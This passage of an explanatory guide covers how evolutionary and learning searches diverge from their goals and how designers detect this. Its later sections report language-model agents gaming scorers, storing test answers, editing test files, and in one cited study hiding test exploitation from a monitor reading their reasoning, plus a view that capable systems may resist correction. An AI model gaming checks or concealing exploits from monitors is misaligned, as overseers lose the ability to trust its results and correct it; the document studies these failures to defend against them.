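Suppose again that proxy and goal follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. Among the top 10 per cent on the proxy, the correlation is only about 0.48, although nothing has gone wrong. These candidates all have similar proxy scores, so the proxy can explain little of the difference between them, while everything else that affects the goal varies as much as before. The expected correlation is

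r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation in the whole population and u is the spread of proxy scores among the selected candidates, divided by the spread in the whole population. Spread here means the standard deviation. For the top 10 per cent, u is 0.41.

| Candidates kept | u | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.48 |
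| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.45 in the top tenth is therefore no cause for concern, but one near zero would be. The two are harder to tell apart in small samples. A population of 300 has only 30 candidates in its top tenth, and if the population is healthy, the correlation among those 30 will fall between about 0.15 and 0.72 in 19 cases out of 20.

The slope, which is the average change in the goal for each extra point of proxy, is a better measure. In this example it is 0.8 in both the whole population and the top tenth, because selecting on the proxy doesn't change it. A slope that shrinks towards zero or turns negative is a sign that the relationship has changed. Estimating the slope takes a fair amount of data. With 30 candidates from the top tenth the standard error is about 0.27, and with 300 it is about 0.08.

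Both calculations assume that the goal rises linearly with the proxy and that the scatter around that line is the same at every proxy value. They are only a rough guide to later generations, because a population that has bred for a while also loses variety in traits the proxy doesn't measure.

### Retest the champion under new conditions

A champion's recorded score reflects ability, luck and dependence on the exact conditions of the run. The designer needs two retests to separate them, one with new random starts under the old conditions and one under changed conditions. The drop from the recorded score to the first retest is mostly due to luck, and any further drop comes from the change of conditions.

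The drop due to luck can be large. If 100 candidates are equally good and each gets one noisy score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 12.5 points too high on average. A designer who skips the first retest may blame the new conditions for the whole drop.

For robots, the most important change of conditions is from a simulator to the real world. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes a four-legged robot whose controllers evolved in simulation, with the distance covered in ten seconds as fitness. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot. Results on the real robot also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, compared with 55 in simulation. Many other controllers could cover more than 900 millimetres in both settings, but the search did not favour them because fitness measured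 only simulated distance.

Testing on real robots is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a "pseudo-reality", a second simulator with different settings that stands in for the real world. Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, found that controllers do worse in a second simulator even when it is no more complex than the first. This undermines the usual explanation that simulators are too simple. The controllers had apparently adapted to details of the first simulator and would have done worse almost anywhere else.

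In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) then checked how well pseudo-reality predicts what real robots do. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all tested on swarms of small two-wheeled robots in tasks such as gathering in one place or carrying virtual items to a nest. About half were neural networks produced by evolutionary algorithms. Most of the rest came from modular methods, which assemble ready-made behaviours, and people designed the remainder.

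The pseudo-reality differed from the original simulator only in its noise. The wheels were three times as noisy and the light sensors 18 times as noisy, and a robot failed to locate a neighbour 90 per cent of the time instead of 85. Ligot and Birattari also tried simulators with randomly chosen noise levels. For each controller they calculated

error = ((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)²

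They also compared 43,520 pairs of controllers to see how often each simulator picked the one that did better on real robots. The loss in the last row is how far the chosen controller fell short of the better one, or zero if the choice was correct.

| | Original simulator | Fixed pseudo-reality | One random pseudo-reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all controllers | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, evolved networks | almost 26 | 1.0 | 1.58 |
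| Median error, modular controllers | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Better controller picked (%) | 47 | 54 | 51 |
| Average loss from the choice (%) | 26 | 22 | 24 |

An error of 26 means that the prediction was off by about five times the real performance. For evolved networks, pseudo-reality therefore predicts real performance far better than the original simulator does, although an error of 1.0 still means being off by as much as the real performance.

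The pseudo-reality test is much less useful for choosing between controllers. Its score of 54 per cent is only slightly better than chance. When the two controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a human design, pseudo-reality correctly identified the better one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the original simulator. Within a family, both were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A designer with ten champions from ten runs of the same algorithm is comparing within a family, so the test can show that these champions are fragile but probably not which one to keep.

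Testing in several random simulators and taking the median result improved the predictions, but accuracy improved little beyond about ten simulators. Picking the better controller worked best with 30 to 50 simulators and slightly worse with 500. The method therefore needs only modest computation. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for example, uses pseudo-reality as a routine step and runs each finished controller ten times in each of two simulators.

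The pseudo-reality is useful because the search has not used it, rather than because it is more realistic, and it loses that advantage if designers evolve controllers there. Ligot and Birattari tried designing controllers in the pseudo-reality with two methods. Evolved networks from the original simulator lost 81 per cent of their performance on real robots, and those from the pseudo-reality lost 86 per cent.

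The researchers found the fixed pseudo-reality by trial and error, looking for noise levels that reproduced a performance drop already seen on real robots. A designer in a new field may have no such drop to match. Pseudo-reality also can't reveal a bad fitness measure, such as one that rewards a tall creature for falling over, because the creature will fall over in any simulator with gravity.

### Replace the partner

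When an agent's score depends on a partner, the designer can swap the partner for something that lacks one of the partner's properties. The replacement can be a recording, a swinging decoy or a stranger, as in the perceptual crossing experiments. The designer then compares the agent's scores with its usual partner and with each replacement.

An agent that makes as many contacts with a recording as with a live partner doesn't need a response to make them. If an agent makes far fewer contacts with a stranger than with its original partner, the original pair probably relied on a convention that works only between the two of them. Retests in those experiments found weaknesses of both kinds.

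A designer who replaces the live partner with a recording has to shift the agent's starting position slightly or add some noise, so that the recording no longer fits the agent's movements. Otherwise, if the simulation has no randomness and the agent starts exactly where it did during the recording, it receives the same signals and makes the same movements as before. The recording then does as well as the live partner, even if the agent depends entirely on being answered.

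One decoy isn't enough either, because the crossing agent's response changed abruptly with the decoy's speed and swing. Each test is an ordinary simulation, so trying a champion with three replacements from 100 starting positions takes 300 simulations. EvoFlock runs about 1,200 in the equivalent of a single generation.

An agent can pass these tests without benefiting its partner. If it provokes other agents into chasing it, its interaction count will fall when a recording replaces them, because the recording can't react to it. The test correctly shows that the agent depends on the others' response, but not that the response was worth having.

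### Watch the agents and trace sudden jumps

A designer who watches the agents can spot a failure that nobody thought to measure, but there is usually too much to watch. EvoFlock tests about 30,000 candidates in a run, and watching one 17-second flight from each would take about 140 hours.

The designer can start by looking for sudden jumps in fitness. This requires the program to save every candidate's settings, parents, score and random seeds. After the run, the designer traces the champion's ancestors back to the first generation and lists the largest gains from parent to child. For each gain, the designer watches the parent and child fly from the same starting position and compares their settings. Checking ten jumps takes 20 flights, or about six minutes. If several settings changed at once, restoring the old values one at a time shows which change caused the jump.

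When the candidates are programs, the change is often easy to read. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system in which language-model agents write the new candidates. Vesper stores each program's ancestry, score and code changes, along with the agent's description of what it tried. In the cache experiments, comparing the child's code with its parent's would have revealed the five missing characters.

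Some jumps are real discoveries, so a jump is only a reason to investigate. Some failures also occur without a jump. Sims's falling creatures appeared in the first runs, so there were no better-behaved ancestors to compare them with. A habit that grows slightly stronger in every generation, like EvoFlock's increasingly straight flight paths, has no single step that stands out.

### Turn the search on the model

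Besides examining what the search has already found, a designer can use a search to look for problems. Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, proposed using an automatic search to find settings under which a simulation model's conclusions no longer hold. Miller tried this on World3, a well-known model of global dynamics, and found small effects that had a large influence on the results.

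Testers often change one setting at a time, which misses effects that depend on a combination. Suppose a model's forecast shifts by a × b, where a and b are small changes to two of its settings. Changing either one alone has no effect. A search that varies both together and keeps the changes that move the forecast most will find the combination quickly.

The same idea can test a fitness function. The search looks for candidates that reach a given score but do as badly as possible on the goal. In the constructed example of the agent that seeks company, nine-minute meetings gave 6 meetings an hour and a benefit of 30. The search would look for the lowest benefit among agents with at least 6 meetings an hour. It could find one that spends half of each hour seeking company and keeps its meetings to four minutes, which also gives 6 meetings an hour but a benefit of zero. The designer would then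 know, before starting the main run, that agents with the same fitness can differ this much in benefit.

Alternatively, the designer can keep one champion fixed and search for conditions that make its score collapse, varying the arena size, the simulator's time step or the number of other agents. This is closer to what Miller did, and more thorough than retesting under a few conditions the designer thought of.

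A reversed search can take as much computation as the original one, although it can stop as soon as it finds a convincing example. It needs a measure of the goal that a computer can calculate thousands of times. When only people can judge the goal, an easier check is to ask a person or a language model how the fitness function could go wrong, as AlphaEvolve's critique step does. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the fitness function is sound in either case, since the main search may find a flaw by chance or by running for longer. The reversed search can also produce strange candidates that an ordinary run would never reach, and the designer then has to decide whether they matter.

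### Inspect evolved code automatically

Nobody can read tens of thousands of evolved programs, so some systems have a language model read them. In Vesper, after the evaluator scores each program, a second agent inspects it and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, scored by the sum of the radii. The best earlier results were a little over 2.63. With the second agent switched off, the stronger of two language models produced programs that scored more than ten billion. With it switched on, the second agent flagged about 8 per cent of that model's programs, or 17 per cent when the model could also consult a record of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs, and that model produced no impossible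 scores even when the second agent was off. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from two models and two runs per setting.

The benefit of inspection to the search is less clear. The stronger model's best legitimate score was 2.63599 with and without inspection. Inspection also used part of a fixed computing budget, so the stronger model wrote 338 programs instead of 452. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged programs were really exploits, or how many exploits the second agent missed.

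In this task, simple arithmetic would have caught the worst cases. The circles can't cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. For the runs without inspection, the researchers discarded every score above 3 afterwards. Checking a limit like this takes almost no computation and never rejects a program that follows the rules, but it would miss a program that overlaps its circles very slightly to score 2.65.

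*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides the error rates that the Vesper experiment lacks, though for coding agents that work on one program at a time rather than for an evolutionary search. The researchers gave each of three commercial agents 154 difficult programming problems. The agents could see most of the tests for each program and edit the files that ran them. The researchers then compared three ways of catching agents that had passed the tests without solving the problem.

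They hid up to 30 per cent of the original tests to use as held-out tests. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven cheated, for example by storing the expected answers. Three used shortcuts that work only on some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. On the 145 problems with sound tests, no program with stored answers passed the hidden tests, but three programs that used shortcuts did, because the hidden tests were too similar to the visible ones.

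Checking whether the agent had edited the test files was the least useful method. It raised about half a dozen alarms, all for the same agent, whose programs were correct each time. In most of these cases, the agent had deleted a test file after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. The check also can't detect stored answers, since an agent can put them in its own program without editing the test files.

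A language model that read the finished programs did best. On 308 programs from two of the agents, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 real cases and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the others. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. On the problems with sound tests, it had no known misses and one false alarm. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed half of the real cases. Gabor and colleagues checked every flagged program by hand but only a sample of the rest, so there may be more misses than they found. They note that contest problems are short and that other researchers have had less success using models to judge larger programs.

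Missing one case in six is a bigger problem in an evolutionary search. The second agent in Vesper flagged an average of 26 programs per run in one setting. If a run produced 26 exploits and a judge had a one-in-six chance of missing each, independently of the others, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of catching them all. One missed exploit may be enough, because its high score makes it likely to become a parent. False alarms usually do less harm, since the search can afford to lose one good program in a hundred, unless the judge tends to reject the most original ones.

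Some checks also take more resources than others, so it makes sense to check arithmetical limits first, then run held-out tests, then use a model judge on the high scorers that remain. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-out tests as a filter in this way for large studies, but note that some shortcuts still pass.

### A test plan for an interaction count

Suppose a designer wants agents to help one another and plans to score them on the number of contacts they make. The designer should decide before the first run what evidence would count as divergence, because after a two-week wait for results, almost any behaviour can look reasonable.

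The program should log every contact, not just the total. It needs the following records:

- when the contact began and ended, and which two agents took part
- who started it, whether the other agent responded, and which of them left
- what each agent gained from it, such as food, information or progress on a shared task
- how many contacts each agent in the population received, including the agents that received none

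The gain is the held-out measure, and the other records help explain changes in it. In the constructed example, the log would show the benefit falling as meetings shortened from nine minutes to five.

Early in the run, once agents have started to meet, the designer should measure the count and the gain for a few hundred candidates. The slope between them is the baseline for later generations. During the run, the program records both numbers for the best candidate and for a random sample. Testing for a significant fall in each of 100 generations would produce about five false alarms at the usual 5 per cent level, so it is better to choose a few checkpoints in advance, such as generations 20, 50 and 100, and to repeat the whole run at least five times. The count and the gain have diverged if, in most of the runs, the average count rises between two checkpoints while the average gain falls by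 clearly more than its sampling error.

After evolution ends, the designer retests each champion from new starting conditions, then in a simulator with different noise, and then with replacement partners. The designer should choose partners that can reveal the ways an interaction count misleads.

| Replacement partner | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Recording of a real partner, from a shifted start | The count is nearly as high as with a live partner |
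| Objects that swing back and forth at several speeds | The agent stays with any of them |
| Partner that moves away after every contact | The agent follows it, and the count rises |
| Partner that responds but never gives anything | The agent stays, although better partners are nearby |
| Copy of the agent itself, alongside useful strangers | The agent spends most of its time with the copy |
| Champion from another run | The count or the gain collapses |

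For agents built on language models, the recording can be replies taken from a different conversation, and the swinging object can be a program that answers every message with the same friendly question. If an agent keeps talking to either one for as long as it would to a real partner, it is collecting replies without using them.

These results need to be read together. A high count with a recording shows that the agent can score without a response, but it may still help a live partner, and the gain in the log will then be high. The evidence for divergence is strong when the gain has fallen and a decoy also shows how the agent keeps its count up. If the gain holds steady but one decoy fools the agent, the designer has found a weakness that selection has not yet exploited, and should check whether it does so in longer runs.

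The held-out gain also must not influence decisions between runs. If the designer makes 20 runs and keeps the champion with the highest gain, the gain becomes part of the selection. Even if all 20 champions were equally good, the best would appear almost 1.9 standard errors above the average by luck alone. The same thing happens more slowly when a designer keeps adjusting the fitness function until the gain looks right. The designer should therefore reserve a separate measure, or a set of partners that no earlier test has used, and use it only once, after making every other choice.

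## Which changes to the fitness function or the search help?

A run can end with a bad champion for two reasons. The fitness function may have the wrong optimum, giving its highest score to something the designer would reject, like Peter Krcah's motionless tower. Or the optimum may be right but hard to reach, because the changes that lead towards it lower the score at first. Researchers call this second kind of function deceptive. A better search helps when the function is deceptive, but when the optimum is wrong, it may only find the unwanted solution sooner.

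The designer can often find out whether the search or the fitness function is at fault by building a reasonably good candidate by hand and running it through the evaluator. If this candidate scores higher than the champion, the search has missed something the fitness function would have rewarded. If the champion scores higher but is plainly worse, the fitness function is wrong. The test needs only a few evaluations, but someone has to be able to build the candidate.

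### When the slopes mislead

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. They tested the effect of deception with a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze in a fixed time. The usual fitness function scored the robot by how close it was to the exit when time ran out. The function's optimum is correct, because only a robot at the exit gets the top score. But some dead ends are close to the exit, and a robot that has evolved to stop in one has to move away from the exit and lose fitness before it can do better.

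Their alternative, novelty search, doesn't score progress at all. It rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual in their time. The score is

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where d₁ to d_k measure how far the candidate's behaviour is from the k most similar behaviours found so far. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it stopped, and each d was the squared distance between two stopping places. The first robot to reach a dead end scores well, but later ones score badly there, so selection favours robots that stop somewhere else. The program checks every robot to see whether it has reached the exit, and ends the run when one has.

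| Maze | Solved with the usual fitness | Solved with novelty search | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the usual fitness function. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting at random.

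The last row shows a limit. With two walls gone, a robot can always stop somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, so it no longer has to learn to get through the maze. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 isn't statistically significant. Agents in an open-ended social simulation may have just as many useless ways to be different.

Novelty search also takes some human time, because a designer has to decide what counts as different behaviour. The choice needn't be very precise. When Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into only 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, the search still worked, but took about three times as many evaluations. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places then looked the same. Comparing each candidate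 with a growing archive takes extra computation, though limiting the archive to 250 entries did no harm in this maze.

### The best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward doing something well. Quality-diversity methods look for many different kinds of candidate and the best example of each. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, one of the simplest. The designer chooses a fitness function and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into steps. This produces a grid in which one cell might hold tall, light robots and another short, heavy ones.

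The program fills some cells with random candidates. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's features and fitness. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with lower fitness. A light robot therefore never competes with a heavy one, and a mediocre candidate can survive long enough to become the ancestor of a good one elsewhere on the grid.

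Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. When they traced the ancestry of four of the best networks, they found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They call these data preliminary, but the result fits the maze experiment.

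The main drawback of MAP-Elites is the computation it requires. Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that it needs a great many evaluations. Four features with ten steps each make 10,000 cells. If each simulation takes ten minutes, evaluating just one candidate per cell would take a single computer 69 days.

Novelty search and MAP-Elites don't correct a wrong goal. Novelty search still needs a test for success, and if the test is whether a creature's centre of gravity has reached a certain height, a creature shaped like a tower will pass. In MAP-Elites, the fitness function determines which solution each cell keeps, so an exploit can win a cell as it would win an ordinary run.

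MAP-Elites can limit the damage, though, if one of its features is the trait that candidates exploit. In the constructed example of the agent that seeks company, selection on the number of meetings made the meetings too short. If the designer makes meeting length a feature, with one cell for each length from 1 to 59 minutes, the winner in every cell spends the whole hour seeking company, since it can't raise its count by shortening its meetings. The winners' benefits range from zero for one-minute meetings to 32.7 for ten-minute ones, and the designer has to measure the benefit of only 59 agents to find the best. If the feature were walking speed instead, agents with one-minute meetings could win every cell.

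### Adding objectives and constraints

The obvious way to fix a fitness function that leaves something out is to add it, but it's hard to know how much weight to give the addition. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier project that evolved soft robots from four materials, one of them stiff like bone. The researchers wanted more bone, but the robots rarely used it, whatever settings the team tried. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew in advance how much was right.

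A constraint has the same difficulty. If the designer of the company-seeking agent requires meetings to last at least five minutes, selection on the count produces five-minute meetings and a benefit of 10 an hour. A minimum of ten minutes gives the best possible benefit, 32.7, and a minimum of twenty gives 17. So the constraint works well only if the designer already has a fair idea of how long a good meeting lasts. Someone also has to set the threshold for a gate like the one on the crossing reward, which was zero until a pair stayed close.

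Multi-objective methods avoid fixing the weights in advance. They discard a candidate only if another scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the designer scores both the number of meetings and the total minutes in company. If the agent spends the whole hour seeking company, longer meetings always mean fewer meetings but more minutes together. No meeting length beats another on both objectives, so the search keeps them all, from useless one-minute meetings to excellent ten-minute ones. The two objectives rule out agents that spend less time seeking company, but a person has to choose from the rest.

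Combining the objectives into one number removes that choice, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. If the designer multiplies the two scores, as EvoFlock does with its objectives, one-minute meetings get 30 × 30 = 900 and ten-minute meetings get about 5.5 × 54.5, or 298. The product therefore favours the meetings that have no benefit, even though the two objectives err in opposite directions.

More objectives also make it harder to select between candidates. If two random candidates differ on two unrelated objectives, one is better on both half the time. With ten objectives, one is better on all of them in only about one in 500 comparisons, so nearly every candidate survives and the search makes little progress. Lehman and Stanley note that multi-objective methods can still get stuck on deceptive slopes, and that an extra objective can make a problem easier or harder.

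The biggest limitation of additions to the fitness function is that somebody has to think of each omission. An agent required to hold ten-minute meetings may hold all of them with a copy of itself, and the designer then needs another rule. Additions are therefore most useful for failures that someone has already seen, and each one takes human time to write, tune and test in a new run.

### Stopping early

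If performance on the goal improves at first and then gets worse, the designer could stop the search at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when that peak comes for agents that learn from rewards in small artificial worlds.

Their argument is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point in a space, positioned by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The proxy reward increases in one direction through this space and the true reward in another. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight towards more proxy reward also increases the true reward. But only some behaviours are possible, so the agent eventually reaches the edge of the possible region. It can then gain more proxy reward only by moving along the edge, which may reduce the true reward.

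Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. If the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it moves at an angle of at most φ + θ to the direction of the true reward. The true reward can't fall as long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees. Since the proxy gained per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, the rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the greatest possible gain per unit

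The designer can continue until the gain falls to 17 per cent of its maximum if the proxy is at most 10 degrees off, but has to stop at 87 per cent if the proxy may be 60 degrees off.

In 30,400 experiments with randomly generated rewards, the true reward dropped at some point in 19.3 per cent. Stopping by this rule prevented the drop every time, but it also reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the kind of world. This is because the rule guards against the worst goal that θ allows, and the real goal is usually less bad.

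The guarantee depends on knowing the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer thinks, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that experts could estimate the angle by scoring some behaviours on the true reward, but this takes human time. Measuring how far a behaviour has moved also takes a lot of computation in a large world, and the result is imprecise.

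The experiments did not use evolution. The proof covers only scores that add up rewards for individual actions, so it doesn't apply to a product of objectives like EvoFlock's or to the greatest height a jumper reaches.

In an evolutionary search, it's more practical to save the best candidate from every generation, record a held-out measure, and go back to the generation where that measure peaked. This would have recovered the genuine cache policy that one search discarded in favour of a program that kept every token. The designer then needs another held-out measure for the final test. The generations after the peak are wasted unless the designer stops the run when the measure starts to fall.

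Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, meaning systems built to do a wide range of tasks as people would like. Predicting it would require knowing how common the proxy's very large errors are, which in turn requires knowing exactly what people want. Anyone who could write that down would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues therefore propose limiting optimisation, with a safety margin, or limiting the size of the model.

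Their argument about prediction is persuasive for goals that broad, but it's hard to see how anyone could choose the size of the margin without some idea of where the turning point is. The argument also doesn't rule out noticing the turning point after passing it. That is often good enough for a simulated flock, because the designer can return to an earlier candidate. Maier and colleagues don't think it is good enough for very capable systems, which they expect to resist correction.

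### Updating the evaluator with the candidates

An evaluator that learns from examples can become outdated during a run, because the candidates change and it has seen few like the new ones. The designer can update it in a cycle:

1. Run the search for a while against the current evaluator.
2. Collect the highest scorers and have people judge them.
3. Retrain the evaluator with those judgements added.
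4. Rescore the population, since the stored scores come from the old evaluator, and continue the search.

Human judging removes any exploit that the judges recognise. Judging 200 conversations in each of ten rounds, at five minutes each, takes 167 hours of human time. Rescoring the population adds about one generation's worth of evaluations per round.

The cycle can also make an error permanent. Suppose an agent evolves to give confident answers, some of them wrong, and judges who can't check the facts rate those answers highly. The retrained evaluator then scores confidence even higher, and selection removes the agents that admit uncertainty, so the judges no longer see an alternative. Each round brings the evaluator and the judges into closer agreement, which looks like progress. Replacing the judges with another language model saves time but adds that model's errors. Comparing candidates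 with each other instead of scoring them one at a time wouldn't help, because the confident answer would still win.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning and conclude that models and evaluators often come to share blind spots. They report that repeatedly updating the evaluator reduced over-optimisation only with certain choices of update method and carried-over data. In another study they cite, a monitor read the reasoning of coding agents and detected them exploiting their tests. When the researchers used the monitor's verdict in training, some agents learned to keep exploiting the tests without mentioning it in their reasoning.

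Coevolution, where two populations evolve together and each helps determine the other's fitness, has similar problems. According to Lehman and Stanley, the two sides may settle at a mediocre level or keep returning to earlier strategies. One side may also get so far ahead that the other always loses, so selection can't distinguish between the losers. An updated evaluator can fall into a similar cycle if it learns to catch a new exploit but forgets an old one, so it makes sense to keep examples of every earlier exploit in its training data. These examples won't expose an error that all participants share, so the designer also needs outside evidence, such as a reference book to check the agent's answers against.

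### Changing how the agents breed

When two agents share an environment, each affects the other's score, even if nobody planned it. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis studied this indirect interference and tried to reduce its effects by changing the agents rather than the fitness function.

Their agents live on a grid of 19 by 19 squares, divided by a river. Each has to collect two objects, one on either side, and can cross only if there are two stones in the same part of the river. The fitness function is

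fitness = (objects collected) / 2 − 0.1 × s(s + 1) / 2 − (1 if the agent falls in)

where s is the number of stones the agent has placed. An agent that builds the bridge alone and collects both objects scores 0.7. If two agents place one stone each, both can score 0.9, and an agent that uses a bridge built by the other scores 1.0. The agents can't sense each other, so they notice only that the river sometimes has stones in it.

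Interference had a strong effect. Barnes and colleagues took ten agents that had evolved to cross alone, put them in 30 random pairs and let them keep evolving. In every pair, at least one agent lost the ability to cross alone. Usually one agent came to depend on the other's bridge, and its fitness rose to 1.0 even though it could not have crossed without its partner.

The researchers then changed the breeding rule. Normally, the program keeps a population of 25 and replaces candidates through three-way tournaments like EvoFlock's. Under the new rule, one replacement in ten was a candidate built by taking the median of each connection weight across the population. They call this "traditional action", because the new agent does roughly what most of its population does. For comparison, they also tested a rule that made one replacement in ten completely random. For each rule, they ran 100 experiments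 in which two populations evolved together for 1.5 million generations, starting from random networks.

| Replacement rule | Mean final fitness | Median final fitness | Mean number of fitness changes | Median number of fitness changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary children only | 0.676 | 0.6 | 150 | 10 |
| One in ten from the population median | 0.669 | 0.5 | 64 | 7.5 |
| One in ten random | 0.870 | 1.0 | 4,556 | 187.5 |

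Median-based replacements cut the average number of fitness changes by more than half, with almost no effect on average fitness and very little added computing time. But the statistical evidence is modest. Much of the drop comes from a few very unstable runs, the most extreme of which had 3,967 changes under the ordinary rule and 1,176 under the new one. The drop is just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.098). The spread of fitness over time also fell, significantly in both tests, but the total size of the changes did not fall significantly.

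The final fitness values are more concerning. An agent that hasn't collected both objects scores at most 0.5, so at least half the agents failed under both the ordinary rule and the median rule. Low volatility is only a proxy for reliability, because a population that never learns to cross the river also has a very steady score.

The task is also deceptive. An agent that has collected the object on its own side has a fitness of 0.5. Placing one stone lowers this to 0.4 and placing a second lowers it to 0.2, before crossing raises it to 0.7. Random replacements probably helped the search get past this dip, since all 100 agents reached at least 0.7 with them. But the agents' median score of 1.0 means many of them relied on a partner to build the bridge. A designer might prefer random replacements if the champion can be saved and guaranteed a partner, and median replacements if the agents have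 to keep evolving while in use.

Barnes and colleagues describe their approach as more socially sensitive, but the agents still have no information about each other. The median comes from an agent's own population, not from the agent it meets at the river.

Barnes (2021), in *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, later tried neuromodulation, in which some neurons adjust the activity of others while the agent is running. This lets the agent change its behaviour without waiting for evolution. In highly variable environments, agents with this ability achieved their goals more often and with less volatility. The benefit may not hold everywhere, since the same group describes such flexibility as coming "at the Cost of Volatility" in the title of a related article.
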